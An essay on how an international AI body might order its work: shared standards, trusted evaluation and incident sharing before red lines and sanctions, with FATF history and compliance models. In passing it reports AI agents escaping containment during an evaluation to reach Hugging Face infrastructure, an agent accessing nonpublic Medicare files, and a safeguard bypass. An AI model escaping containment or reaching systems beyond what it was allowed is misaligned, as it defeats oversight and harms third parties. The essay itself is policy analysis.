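# Building standards, evaluation and information exchange before enforcement in an international AI body

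## What would an international AI body build, and what would it enforce?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no international regulator. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the rules they face depend on where they operate. Biometric Update reports in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia and found approaches ranging from a voluntary American federal process to binding duties under California law and the EU's AI Act. Because the systems and their failures cross borders, governments have begun to discuss a new international body for AI.

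In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, proposes a body that would help others check its rules but does not propose any power to punish.

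On one view, which may be right, a new international AI body should build shared standards, trusted evaluation and secure information exchange before it sets red lines or imposes sanctions. The opposite worry arose when six countries and ten AI companies signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, replied that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Judging between these views requires knowing what the body would build and what would count as enforcement.

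### Three things to build

A shared standard is a common written requirement together with an agreed way to tell whether someone has met it. The requirement is usually easier to write than the test. For example, two laboratories can each test whether a model can break into computer networks and get results that nobody can compare, because one gave the model ten attempts and a set of hacking tools while the other gave it one attempt with its safeguards on. A common test procedure would fix the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and the score at which the model counts as dangerous. Developers currently decide much of this themselves. OpenAI, for instance, rates its models against its own "High" and "Critical" cybersecurity thresholds. Fusco argues that a rating should cover the model as the developer will deploy it, and that evaluators should revisit the rating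 after updates or safeguard failures, so the standard's drafters also have to decide how long a result remains valid.

An international body would have to set standards quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that international standard setting tends to be slow, while a frontier model from a year ago is already outdated and widely available. Developers already have a common format for describing how they assess and reduce risks, the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, and the G7 has commended a revised version. The format lets readers compare developers' answers, but they still cannot know whether an answer is true.

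Trusted evaluation is testing whose results states accept even when the results go against them. The obvious example in AI is an outside evaluator with access to a model before its release. Evaluators can be given more or less access. One who can only type questions into the public product sees roughly what a customer sees. One with the employee-like access proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, could test versions without safeguards and talk to the people who trained the model. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that laboratories hand over models up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

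But access alone does not produce trust. Beijing and Washington would each have to accept a foreign evaluator's bad finding about one of their own country's models. Fusco would require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, which would help a little. Biometric Update notes that it is still unsettled whether one jurisdiction would recognise another's evaluation.

Evaluators can also examine a country's oversight of AI. Robert Trager and others propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, leaving each state to set up its own regulator. They suggest this would expose fewer industry secrets than international monitoring inside each country, according to the literature review *International AI Institutions*.

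Secure information exchange is the confidential sharing of incidents, vulnerabilities and test results under agreed limits on use. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, had accessed nonpublic files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. After an incident like this, the developer might send a confidential report to its home regulator, which would pass it to the Australian government. The report would describe the weakness the agent used, the credentials and tools it held, and what it accessed. Publishing the full report before the weakness was fixed would show others how to exploit it.

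The bargain includes limits on use as well as secrecy. A developer will write less if the recipient may pass the report to a competitor, and a government will send less if the recipient's intelligence service may turn the vulnerability into a weapon. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French presidency has a similar split in mind for test results, with the non-sensitive ones going into a public directory.

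Verification, which means checking whether a state or company does what it has promised, draws on all of this work. Ho and colleagues list self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, as a mild form. Bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) go further and review whether countries have adopted good rules and sometimes whether they apply them. In the most intrusive form, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. The more intrusive the checking, the harder it is to get states to agree to it.

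It is more useful to separate verification from enforcement, which starts when a party faces consequences for breaking a promise. An inspector who reports a broken promise in confidence has not yet imposed any consequences. Scholars often treat verification as part of enforcement, and *International AI Institutions* covers inspection regimes in the same chapter as bans.

### The enforcement ladder

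Enforcement is any step that penalizes non-compliance. These steps range in severity from public criticism to loss of market access.

1. Published findings. The body tells the world what its evaluators found, for example that a developer released a model without the agreed tests, or that a country has no regulator able to demand them. The cost is embarrassment, plus whatever customers and investors make of the news.
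2. A remedial plan. The state or company accepts a list of repairs with dates, and the evaluators come back to check. This costs work and some freedom of action.
3. Public listing. The body names those who remain deficient. A list compresses a long report into a label that a bank or a procurement office can act on without reading the report. For AI, a scholar named Gutierrez has proposed "red notice" alerts, which developers could contest before an arbitration board.
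4. Market-access conditions. States keep out AI products from developers or countries that lack a certificate, much as they keep out flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Trager and others would extend the barrier to jurisdictions whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified places, which gives certified countries a reason to police their own imports.
5. Sanctions. A state or company pays a penalty for breaking a rule: a fine, a suspended licence, a cut-off from advanced chips. One early proposal, by Nindler, would in extreme cases have the UN Security Council back the rules with force.

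Access conditions and sanctions place the burden of proof on different parties, though they may feel the same to a company that has just lost its customers. An access condition requires the developer to show that its model passed a test, while a sanction requires someone to show that the developer broke a rule. An access condition can therefore work with less evidence of wrongdoing, which may explain some of its appeal, but it needs a test good enough to pass safe models and fail dangerous ones.

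Governments sometimes enforce restrictions before agreeing on standards and evaluations. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update writes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. An agreed test and an evaluator whom both sides trusted would have helped answer those questions.

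An international body does not have to climb the ladder itself. Three existing institutions recur as models, and each leaves part of the work to others:

- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, reviews how well countries meet them, and publicly lists the deficient ones.
- The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up in 2009, coordinates national financial regulators and watches for risks to the financial system, without power to bind its members.
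- The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and can report breaches to the UN Security Council, which decides on any UN sanctions.

The September call does not include a power to punish, but a body that only enables verification could still supply the finding that a dozen governments use as grounds to close their markets. Whether the body would also have enforcement powers of its own is an open question.

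### Red lines and sanctions

A red line is an AI behaviour, use or capability that states agree to prohibit outright. States can declare one many years before they punish any breach. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but its members still have no agreed way to check compliance, let alone automatic penalties. They tried to negotiate a verification regime and failed, which Ho and colleagues cite as a warning for AI. Such a prohibition is still useful because accusers can point to its text and national parliaments can write the ban into criminal law, but it does much less against a state that cheats in secret.

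Some proposed red lines for AI depend more than others on systems for measurement and verification. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman would draw the main one at the weaponization of AI, by which he means lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" and, more broadly, systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable. States could declare both prohibitions immediately, but compliance would be harder to check. A software update can remove the human from a weapon's decisions, and "a real risk" of losing control means little until states agree on how to measure it.

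Red lines are also easy to confuse with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability that triggers a duty or a response, which in the September call is a meeting. A developer can lawfully cross a threshold. For instance, if a model scores above an agreed mark on the network intrusion test, its developer might have to restrict it to vetted users. A red line at that mark would instead prohibit anyone from building or releasing the model.

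The complaint about the Paris Call combines two separate problems. Stanciuc points out that the signatories share no risk limits, so they have agreed to measure risk without agreeing what level would be too high. The French presidency's communiqué also gives no sanctions regime and no timetable, according to Libnanews, although President Emmanuel Macron did list "holding those who develop models accountable" among the commitments, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Adding a limit to the text would still leave it without a penalty, and a penalty could not be applied until there was a limit to breach.

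### Three versions of the claim

"Build first, enforce later" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The strict version allows no red lines or sanctions until the capacity exists. Someone then has to decide when the capacity is good enough, and whether it must be good enough for every rule or only the first few.

In the conditional version, the body enforces each rule once evaluators can check it. Hassabis's plan follows this sequence, although he has in mind an American standards body. Laboratories would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", they would have to pass the tests to enter the US market. Some rules would become enforceable sooner than others, because evaluators can easily establish whether a developer gave them access, but not whether its model would deceive them.

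In the parallel version, states prohibit the worst things immediately while they build the capacity. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came close to proposing this in September 2026 when he called for common safety limits together with independent verification, as Arete News reported in *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

The conditional and parallel versions are compatible, at least in their moderate forms, because the first concerns when to punish and the second when to prohibit. A government could declare every red line this year and penalise breaches of each one only once the tests for it are good enough. The strict version rules that out. A harder parallel version, which imposes sanctions from the first day on whatever evidence is available, conflicts with both the strict and conditional versions.

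An incident in July 2026 illustrates the differences more clearly. OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an international body had already existed under the strict version, it would have collected a confidential report, passed the technical lessons to other laboratories and revised its containment standard. OpenAI would not have broken any international rule, because none would have existed.

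Under the conditional version, whether the body could impose a penalty depends on the rule. A duty to notify the regulator within three days, for example, is simple to check, so the body could fine late reports from its first year. A duty to keep agents contained during tests would carry no penalty until evaluators could agree on what counts as adequate containment. Under the parallel version, states would already have declared that no AI agent may break into outside systems, so OpenAI would have been in breach as soon as its agents got in. Consequences beyond a published finding would have depended on how much the evaluators could prove.

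## Why might capacity have to come before sanctions, and why might waiting be a mistake?

Suppose a government has promised that its AI companies will contain their agents during tests, and an agent escapes anyway. The government may have cheated, interpreted "contain" differently from its partners, or lacked a regulator able to inspect laboratories. A sanction might persuade a government that cheated to comply, but it would not supply inspectors to a government that has none. When to introduce sanctions therefore depends partly on why states break their promises, which scholars have debated since the early 1990s.

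Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They trace many apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, states' limited capacity to do what they promised, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Critics call this the managerial view, because its supporters see a breach as a problem for the parties to solve together. On this view, sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

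Chayes and Chayes give an example of ambiguity that resembles the current state of AI testing. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union, as Congress read it, prohibited testing "components" of such a system. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that conscientiously checked each planned test against internal rules and concluded that the test items could not work as components. But the rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A developer that rates its models against its own thresholds may be just as conscientious, but outsiders who cannot see the tests have just as little basis for judging its conclusions.

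Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any state, however poor, can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so the 1963 test ban did not require states to build capacity first. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide is harder to keep. Power stations and drivers produce the gas, so the government has to pass laws, hire inspectors and find the money before emissions fall. Most proposed AI rules resemble the sulphur promise, because governments would have to regulate the companies that train the models. A ban on a government's own use of lethal autonomous weapons is closer to the test ban in the capacity needed to comply, though checking whether other governments comply is a separate problem.

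The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits ozone-destroying chemicals, required its members to report how much they consumed each year. Four years later, only about half had fully complied. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Fines would not have given these countries the ability to measure their consumption.

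The ozone treaties followed what Chayes and Chayes describe as a common solution, starting with a "low obligational ante" and raising it with experience. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than cooperation on research, information exchange and domestic policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFC consumption by 2000, and by 1990 the parties had agreed on a complete phase-out. This is a strong precedent for introducing standards and information exchange before penalties.

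The general theory has less evidence behind it than the ozone story might suggest. Chayes and Chayes think nobody can measure how well states comply overall, so they adopt the tendency to comply as a working assumption. They point to the difficulty of weighing Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They also aim for an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as highway police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. An AI body could tolerate late incident reports in the same way, but it would need to be stricter about a model that helps people make pathogens, and the theory allows for stricter standards where security is at stake.

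### Easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties, but suspect that this is because governments choose treaties they can easily keep. They imagine a school board member who cuts her district's orchestra rehearsals, hears no more wrong notes there than in a neighbouring district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Governments, similarly, rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everybody to break.

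A fair comparison therefore has to account for a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. An agreement that frontier developers will publish their safety policies might show almost perfect compliance because several of them already do. An agreement to hold back the world's best model for six months, with a competitor three months behind, would be much deeper, and a good record on publishing policies would be little evidence that anyone would keep it. Downs and colleagues dispute the depth of even the Montreal Protocol, citing economists who concluded that it wrote into law cuts in CFC emissions that polluters were already prepared to make.

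They use a model of two trading states to connect the depth of an agreement with the punishment needed to sustain it. Both states start with tariffs of 100 percent and would gain from mutual cuts, but each could gain more for a while by raising its own tariff after the other had cut. The only deterrent is that the victim will abandon the agreement for some number of periods. With the values they chose, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts are more tempting to cheat on, so they need longer retaliation. Beyond a cut of about 37 percent, even permanent retaliation is not enough. These percentages apply only to the model, but the relationship should hold wherever a deeper promise is more tempting to break.

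Still, the two camps disagree less about order than one might expect. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they doubt that it can get much further without more enforcement. Research on domestic regulators gives them some support. *Cooperation Deterrence and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* finds that a cooperative approach to firms works only under certain conditions, including suitable sanctions. Firms must also care enough about future dealings with the regulator to forgo a quick gain from evasion. Even a body devoted to building capacity would probably need some penalty in reserve by the time its rules became expensive to follow.

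Which account fits AI better probably depends on the country. A government with no AI regulator and few specialists will mostly need help. The United States and China can afford evaluators, and either might gain a great deal by breaking a rule that slowed its leading companies, so deliberate breaches are a bigger worry there. But wealth does not guarantee competence, since, as Chayes and Chayes point out, Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments presumably had as much will and ability to control exports as any.

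### Bargaining over terms that will last

Sanctions can also cause trouble before anybody breaks a rule, because governments have to agree on the rule first. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt, each holding out for the one it prefers, and then they have to keep one another from cheating on it. When states care about later payoffs and expect to go on dealing with each other, which Fearon calls a long "shadow of the future", they are less likely to cheat because they have more to lose. But bargaining also becomes harder, because a state may put up with years of delay to get better terms if those terms will last for decades.

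In one version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses from delay. The expected time to agreement is then roughly 1/r, where r is the annual rate at which states discount future payoffs. That is about ten years at 10 percent and about five at 20 percent. Fearon cautions that the result may not hold when states can offer each other compromises, and that bargaining theory has no single answer for that case.

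The argument concerns terms that states expect to last, and sanctions matter because they are one way of making terms last. Suppose governments are negotiating the test score at which a model counts as dangerous. If reaching that score only triggers a confidential report, China and the United States can each accept a score they dislike. If it decides who may sell where, each has reason to hold out for a test on which its own companies do well. A founding text without sanctions should therefore be quicker to negotiate.

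Delaying enforcement may save only a modest amount of time, since diplomats can see that this year's reporting threshold might become a market-access threshold in five years, and they will bargain with that in mind. The absence of enforcement doesn't always help, either. Fearon expects states that think nobody can monitor a deal to discuss how monitoring might become possible, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The Paris Call involves some discussion of this kind and is also somewhat vague.

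His model does suggest a remedy. States agree faster when the gains from cooperation last only for a short, fixed time, because holding out then uses up much of those gains. AI standards that expired after eighteen months would similarly lower the stakes, and evaluators would have to replace them frequently anyway. The drawback is that governments would have to renegotiate every eighteen months.

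### False alarms and deterrence

A state willing and able to punish breaches still has to find them. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 model releases breach a rule. The evaluators' test catches 80 percent of breaches, so it flags 4 of the 5. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 95 compliant releases, or 9.5 on average. Of the 13.5 flagged releases, only 4, or about 30 percent, broke the rule. A body that penalised every flagged release would therefore penalise more than twice as many compliant releases as non-compliant ones.

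If the evaluators reduce false alarms to 1 percent, they wrongly flag only 0.95 releases, and about 81 percent of their flags are right. Catching more breaches helps much less. If a test caught all 5 but kept the 10 percent false-alarm rate, only about 34 percent of its flags would be right. Flags are often wrong because breaches are rare. If 20 releases in 100 broke the rule, two-thirds of the original test's flags would be right, so flags become less reliable as developers break the rule less often.

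Evaluators could test the flagged models again. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 77 percent of the models flagged twice would be in breach, but the evaluators would catch only 3.2 of the 5 breaches on average. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two teams that use similar tasks will tend to make similar mistakes.

Tests of AI models can be expected to raise false alarms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) relays the researcher Righetti's argument that tests for dangerous capabilities are more informative when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. The British government's AI institute has itself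 cautioned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well as fairness. Let b be what a developer gains by breaking a rule and F the penalty. The developer pays F with probability p if it breaks the rule and with probability q if it complies. On average, then, a breach is worth b − pF and compliance is worth −qF. The developer does better by complying when

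(p − q)F > b.

Deterrence depends on how much breaking the rules raises a developer's chance of a penalty. Let p be the chance of a penalty if the developer breaks the rules, and q the chance if it complies. If p and q are equal, no fine is large enough to deter it. Downs and colleagues require that a violator lose at least as much from punishment as it gained from the violation. That is the special case in which evaluators catch every breach and never accuse the innocent, so p is 1, q is 0 and the fine F only has to exceed the gain b.

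| Chance of a penalty after a breach (p) | Chance of a penalty despite compliance (q) | Penalty needed to deter (F) | Average cost to a compliant developer at that penalty (qF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 | more than 1.27b | about 0.01b |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | more than 1.43b | about 0.14b |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | more than 5b | about 1.5b |

Weak tests require larger penalties, and those penalties fall on more companies that obeyed the rule. With the worst test in the table, a developer that obeys the rule expects to lose 1.5b, which is more than it would have gained by cheating. A government whose companies faced that expected loss would have good reason to stay out of the body.

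The simplified formula assumes a single decision by a developer that cares only about average outcomes and believes the body will collect the penalty. A company that thinks it is too important to punish will treat F as smaller than the penalty set in the treaty. F is also limited in practice. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders deliberately keep trade penalties low enough that they can still break the rules when domestic pressure is strong, and leaders with a national AI champion might well do the same.

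The calculation is a reason not to punish developers for what an unreliable test appears to show about their models. It is not a reason to avoid penalties for breaking rules that evaluators can check easily. It is usually clear whether a developer filed a report or admitted an evaluator, so p is close to 1, q is close to 0 and a modest fine would be enough.

Unlike a sanction, a temporary hold on a release can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong. In the original example, holding back all 13.5 flagged models stops 4 breaches and delays 9.5 compliant releases. This is worthwhile if letting a breach through does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as delaying a compliant model. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the ratio could be in the thousands.

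### The costs of waiting

The calculations depend on evaluators having time to improve their tests. International bodies tend to develop slowly. The Vienna Convention came eight years after the first conference on the ozone layer, in 1977, and even then it set no limits. The FATF issued its first blacklist eleven years after it was founded. A frontier model goes out of date in about a year. Under a strict "build first" rule, the body might never start enforcing, because each generation of models could need new tests while evaluators were still finishing the last set. The harms that led governments to create the body could then happen before it had any power to prevent them.

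Urgency does not make a poor test better, however. Sanctions based on last year's test would repeat its false alarms and add any errors that new models introduce. A fast-moving technology favours rules that stay useful for longer, such as duties to admit evaluators, report incidents and notify a regulator before a large training run. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review begin with a limit on the computing power used in training, which regulators can detect and count, although some researchers would revise the limit every couple of months. These rules help, but prompt reporting will not stop a dangerous release. If the speed objection is right, the body needs early power to impose temporary holds more than it needs early power to fine.

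Current practice may also become harder to change while the body builds its capacity. Chayes and Chayes argue that officials follow established rules partly out of habit, because they have too little time to reconsider every decision. Without a rule, officials and companies will get used to current practice instead. By the time the body sets a standard, developers will have signed contracts and built data centres on the assumption that this practice will continue.

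Leaving a breach unanswered may also encourage a larger one. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of national territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. Whether this complied with the treaty was debatable, and the United States did not react. The Soviets later built another radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier silence contributed to that decision.

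Later events give more support to waiting. The United States raised the Krasnoyarsk radar repeatedly over several years, tied the matter to progress on further arms control, and never seriously pursued leaving the treaty. The Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. Making future deals harder to get is a mild form of enforcement that required no court or fine. But the Americans could point to a treaty text. An AI body could object to breaches from its first month if states had already agreed on what counted as a breach, which is an argument for declaring some red lines early.

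A more political worry is that a body that starts without sanctions will never add them. States that find its rules easy to follow have no reason to add penalties, and the rest have good reason to refuse them. Downs and colleagues describe eleven fisheries commissions with weak enforcement whose members largely failed to make their own fishermen obey, because each expected the others to let theirs cheat. Mediterranean governments reached consensus on pollution by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping and providing no way to enforce what remained, and pollution increased.

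Some international bodies that start with weak enforcement do strengthen it later. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade regime, used authorised sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation almost automatically. Some scholars credit the change partly to the United States, which had been threatening or imposing penalties on its own. A weak AI body might likewise gain powers because a strong member had lost patience with it, but that would be an undesirable way to gain them.

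The founding text could include the later powers. Penalties for breaking a rule might begin once independent reviewers found that the compliance test's false-alarm rate was below an agreed figure, or on a fixed date unless members voted to postpone them. Fearon's argument implies that this would bring back some of the hard bargaining that leaving out sanctions was meant to avoid. A promise to reconsider penalties in three years would be easier to negotiate but would probably achieve little.

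Finally, a clear prohibition might attract the investment needed to check compliance with it. Governments and companies pay for tests when something depends on the result, and there is currently no international definition of containment on which to base a containment test. Righetti recommends first identifying the result that would persuade policymakers to intervene, then designing a test around it, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. That is easier once policymakers have said what they would prohibit. The Montreal reporting duty offers some support for this argument, because the duty came first and revealed the missing capacity. The regime needed accurate consumption figures, half the members could not supply them, and the others responded with experts and technical help.

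A prohibition can also go unchecked for decades, as the Biological Weapons Convention has. International rules limited oil discharges from tankers from 1954, but for more than two decades tankers exceeded the limits many times over. Compliance became almost perfect only after governments changed the rule. From 1978 they required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see in port, and a ship without the right certificate risked detention at a cost of about $20,000 a day. A prohibition may help to raise money for verification, but governments can save years by prohibiting something they can check. The tanker case supports both sides to some extent, since the visible equipment made violations easy to detect and the threat of detention gave owners a reason to comply.

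### When governments do not want the body yet

These arguments all rest on the assumption that governments want an AI body and are only deciding the order of its work. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts this in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, arguing that institutions designed before political incentives shift will fail, however good the design. The United States hosts most frontier developers and controls much of the chip supply chain, so it could regulate them at home and needs little from other countries. It would not join a Chinese-led body, and countries that depend on American chips and models would hesitate to join one. To check an agreement, outsiders would need access to training processes and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which both the United States and China guard as strategic secrets. Other countries lack the leverage and expertise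 to press them for access.

He argues that even a successfully negotiated agreement might collapse because governments keep changing their minds about how much AI matters and why. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal issue. Once AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from technical advisers, reopened the advisers' compromises, and nearly caused the act to fail. The same could happen to a treaty if its focus shifted from deepfakes to military advantage.

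Leicht instead expects leaders to strike narrow deals in a hurry after something has gone wrong. His models are the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford a naval race and the United States had little need of one. He would prepare by teaching more governments about AI and keeping short, modular proposals "in the drawer" for a crisis.

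His argument counts at least as strongly against a body that begins with sanctions, since a government unwilling to share test results will be even less willing to accept fines. It also weakens the case for scheduling penalties years ahead, because later leaders may not feel bound by the schedule. Governments have shown more interest since he wrote, as the September call to the UN and the Paris Call suggest. But neither statement commits anyone to much, and a government can be interested in AI safety without wanting limits on its own companies.

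A better reply to Leicht starts from his own remedy. Officials can draft a treaty and store it until it is needed, but evaluators need regular practice, and a secure channel that two regulators trust needs regular use. A few willing countries could compare test procedures and exchange incident reports without waiting for Washington and Beijing or asking anyone for model weights. If a crisis then changed the great powers' minds, their leaders could adopt a system that already worked. Leicht warns how badly crisis diplomacy can go, citing the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined the experts because the public wanted Germany punished.

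The naval treaty also supports the case for early preparation more than he acknowledges. According to Downs and colleagues, it had more compliance problems than any other arms control agreement. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. American officials missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from acting on the ones they knew about. The change in incentives persuaded governments to sign, but it didn't give them a reliable way to detect cheating or the will to respond to it.

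## In what order did the FATF acquire its powers?

The FATF began as a temporary task force. The G7 leaders set it up when they met in Paris in July 1989, because they were worried about drug money passing through ordinary banks. Its job was to study money laundering (the disguising of criminal proceeds) and recommend remedies. It was not based on a treaty and had no authority over any government. The G7 countries, eight others and the European Commission took part.

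FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990) came from three working groups, on laundering methods and statistics, legal questions, and administrative and financial cooperation. John Major, then Britain's finance minister, announced its publication in *Mr Major’s Written Parliamentary Answer on Money Laundering* (1990) on 19 April 1990, only nine months after the summit. The report contained the Forty Recommendations, including that countries should make laundering a crime and that banks should know who their customers are. FATF's *The 40 Recommendations*, a later edition, describes them as minimum standards whose details each country works out to suit its own constitution. This flexibility probably helped governments agree quickly, and the speed fits Fearon's argument that they settle sooner when less depends on the terms.

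The 1990 text already contained one provision with consequences for countries that stayed away. Under Recommendation 21, banks were to give special attention to business with people and companies from countries that failed to apply the recommendations. Such attention means more questions, slower payments and sometimes a refusal. The provision went largely unused for several years because the members had not yet agreed how to decide which countries it should apply to.

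The FATF's next step was to check whether members had carried out its recommendations, and its *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992) opens with a chapter on this. Members were already filling in questionnaires about their own laws. They now defined and began a "mutual assessment process", in which officials from some members examine another member. By 1995 every member had been assessed once.

The FATF then began to apply public pressure in 1996, starting with a non-member, the Seychelles, which had passed a law offering immunity from most criminal prosecution to anyone who invested $10 million there. In February the FATF publicly condemned the law and invoked Recommendation 21. In September, after private pressure from other members had failed, it invoked the same recommendation against Turkey, which had joined in 1991 but still had no law against money laundering. Turkey passed one that November.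 In February 2000 the FATF went further and threatened to suspend Austria for letting savers hold anonymous passbook accounts. Austria agreed to abolish them.

In all of these cases, the failure was easy to check. Nobody needed a sophisticated evaluation to see that Turkey had no law, or that an Austrian bank would open an account without asking for a name. The chance of wrongly accusing a compliant country was close to zero, and under that condition a modest penalty can deter.

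### How a mutual evaluation works

A mutual evaluation is the FATF's peer review of a country's laws and how well they work. The assessors are usually five or six officials on loan from other governments, and the FATF's secretariat helps them. A typical team might include a prosecutor, a bank supervisor, a detective and someone from a financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives, analyses and shares reports of suspicious transactions. The IMF or the World Bank leads some evaluations instead, as described in the FATF's procedures for its fourth round of reviews.

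The team first reviews documents, including the country's laws and regulations, its answers to a long questionnaire, and its own assessment of its laundering risks. It then visits the country to meet ministries, police, prosecutors and supervisors, as well as banks, casinos, lawyers and estate agents, who can say whether supervisors actually inspect them. The visit to Turkey lasted from 5 to 21 March 2019, and FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in Turkey* (2019) describes the country's system as it stood at that time, so a law passed the following month would not have counted.

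The assessors send a draft to the country, which may dispute the facts and the ratings. Outside reviewers check whether the team has been harsher or softer than other teams. The disputed ratings then go to the plenary, the meeting of all the members, where the assessed country can argue its case but cannot veto the result. Turkey's ratings date from October 2019 and the report from December, nine months after the visit. That delay is tolerable for banking law, but it would be most of a frontier AI model's life as a product.

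Since the FATF adopted a new methodology in 2013, assessors have rated technical compliance and effectiveness separately. Technical compliance is whether a country has the required laws and institutions, and each of the 40 recommendations gets one of four ratings, from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness is whether those laws and institutions produce results. Assessors rate it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "Immediate Outcomes", which include whether investigators use financial intelligence and whether launderers are convicted. Before 2013, assessors combined the two in one rating for each recommendation, which made it hard to tell whether a country with a poor rating lacked a law or was not applying it.

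Turkey shows why the distinction matters, since a government could evidently have the right office on paper and still be doing too little with it. In the technical ratings of October 2019, reprinted in a follow-up report (FATF, 2021), Turkey was compliant with 11 recommendations, largely compliant with 17, partially compliant with 10 and non-compliant with two. One of the 11 was Recommendation 29, on having a financial intelligence unit. When the FATF later described what Turkey had done to leave the grey list, the first item was putting more of that unit's resources into supervising high-risk businesses and carrying out more on-site inspections, according to the statement reproduced by the compliance website KnowYourCountry. The two findings are compatible, because Recommendation 29 covers the unit's work on suspicious transactions, and in Turkey the same office also supervises businesses.

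Effectiveness is also harder to judge than what a law covers. Two lawyers reading the same statute will mostly agree on whether it covers a given offence, but they may well disagree on whether 40 convictions a year are a lot for a country's size when nobody knows how much laundering goes on there.

The FATF is too small to review every country itself, so regional bodies modelled on it do much of the work. There are nine of them, and the FATF's wider network covers more than 200 countries and territories, according to the editorial *When the FATF comes calling* (2024). They include MONEYVAL, which belongs to the Council of Europe, GAFILAT in Latin America and GIABA in West Africa. Their members have promised to apply the FATF's recommendations and undergo the same kind of evaluation, mostly by neighbours. A Caribbean body was operating in the early 1990s and an Asia-Pacific one from 1997,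 but the network was still incomplete when the FATF began to list countries.

### The list of 2000 to 2006

By the late 1990s members were complaining that they had tightened their laws but launderers could move money through countries or territories that had not. In February 2000 the FATF published 25 criteria for identifying "non-cooperative countries and territories". Some covered gaps in financial regulation, such as anonymous accounts, as well as company laws that hid owners and bank secrecy that blocked foreign investigators. The last few concerned resources, and criterion 25 was the absence of a financial intelligence unit or an equivalent mechanism.

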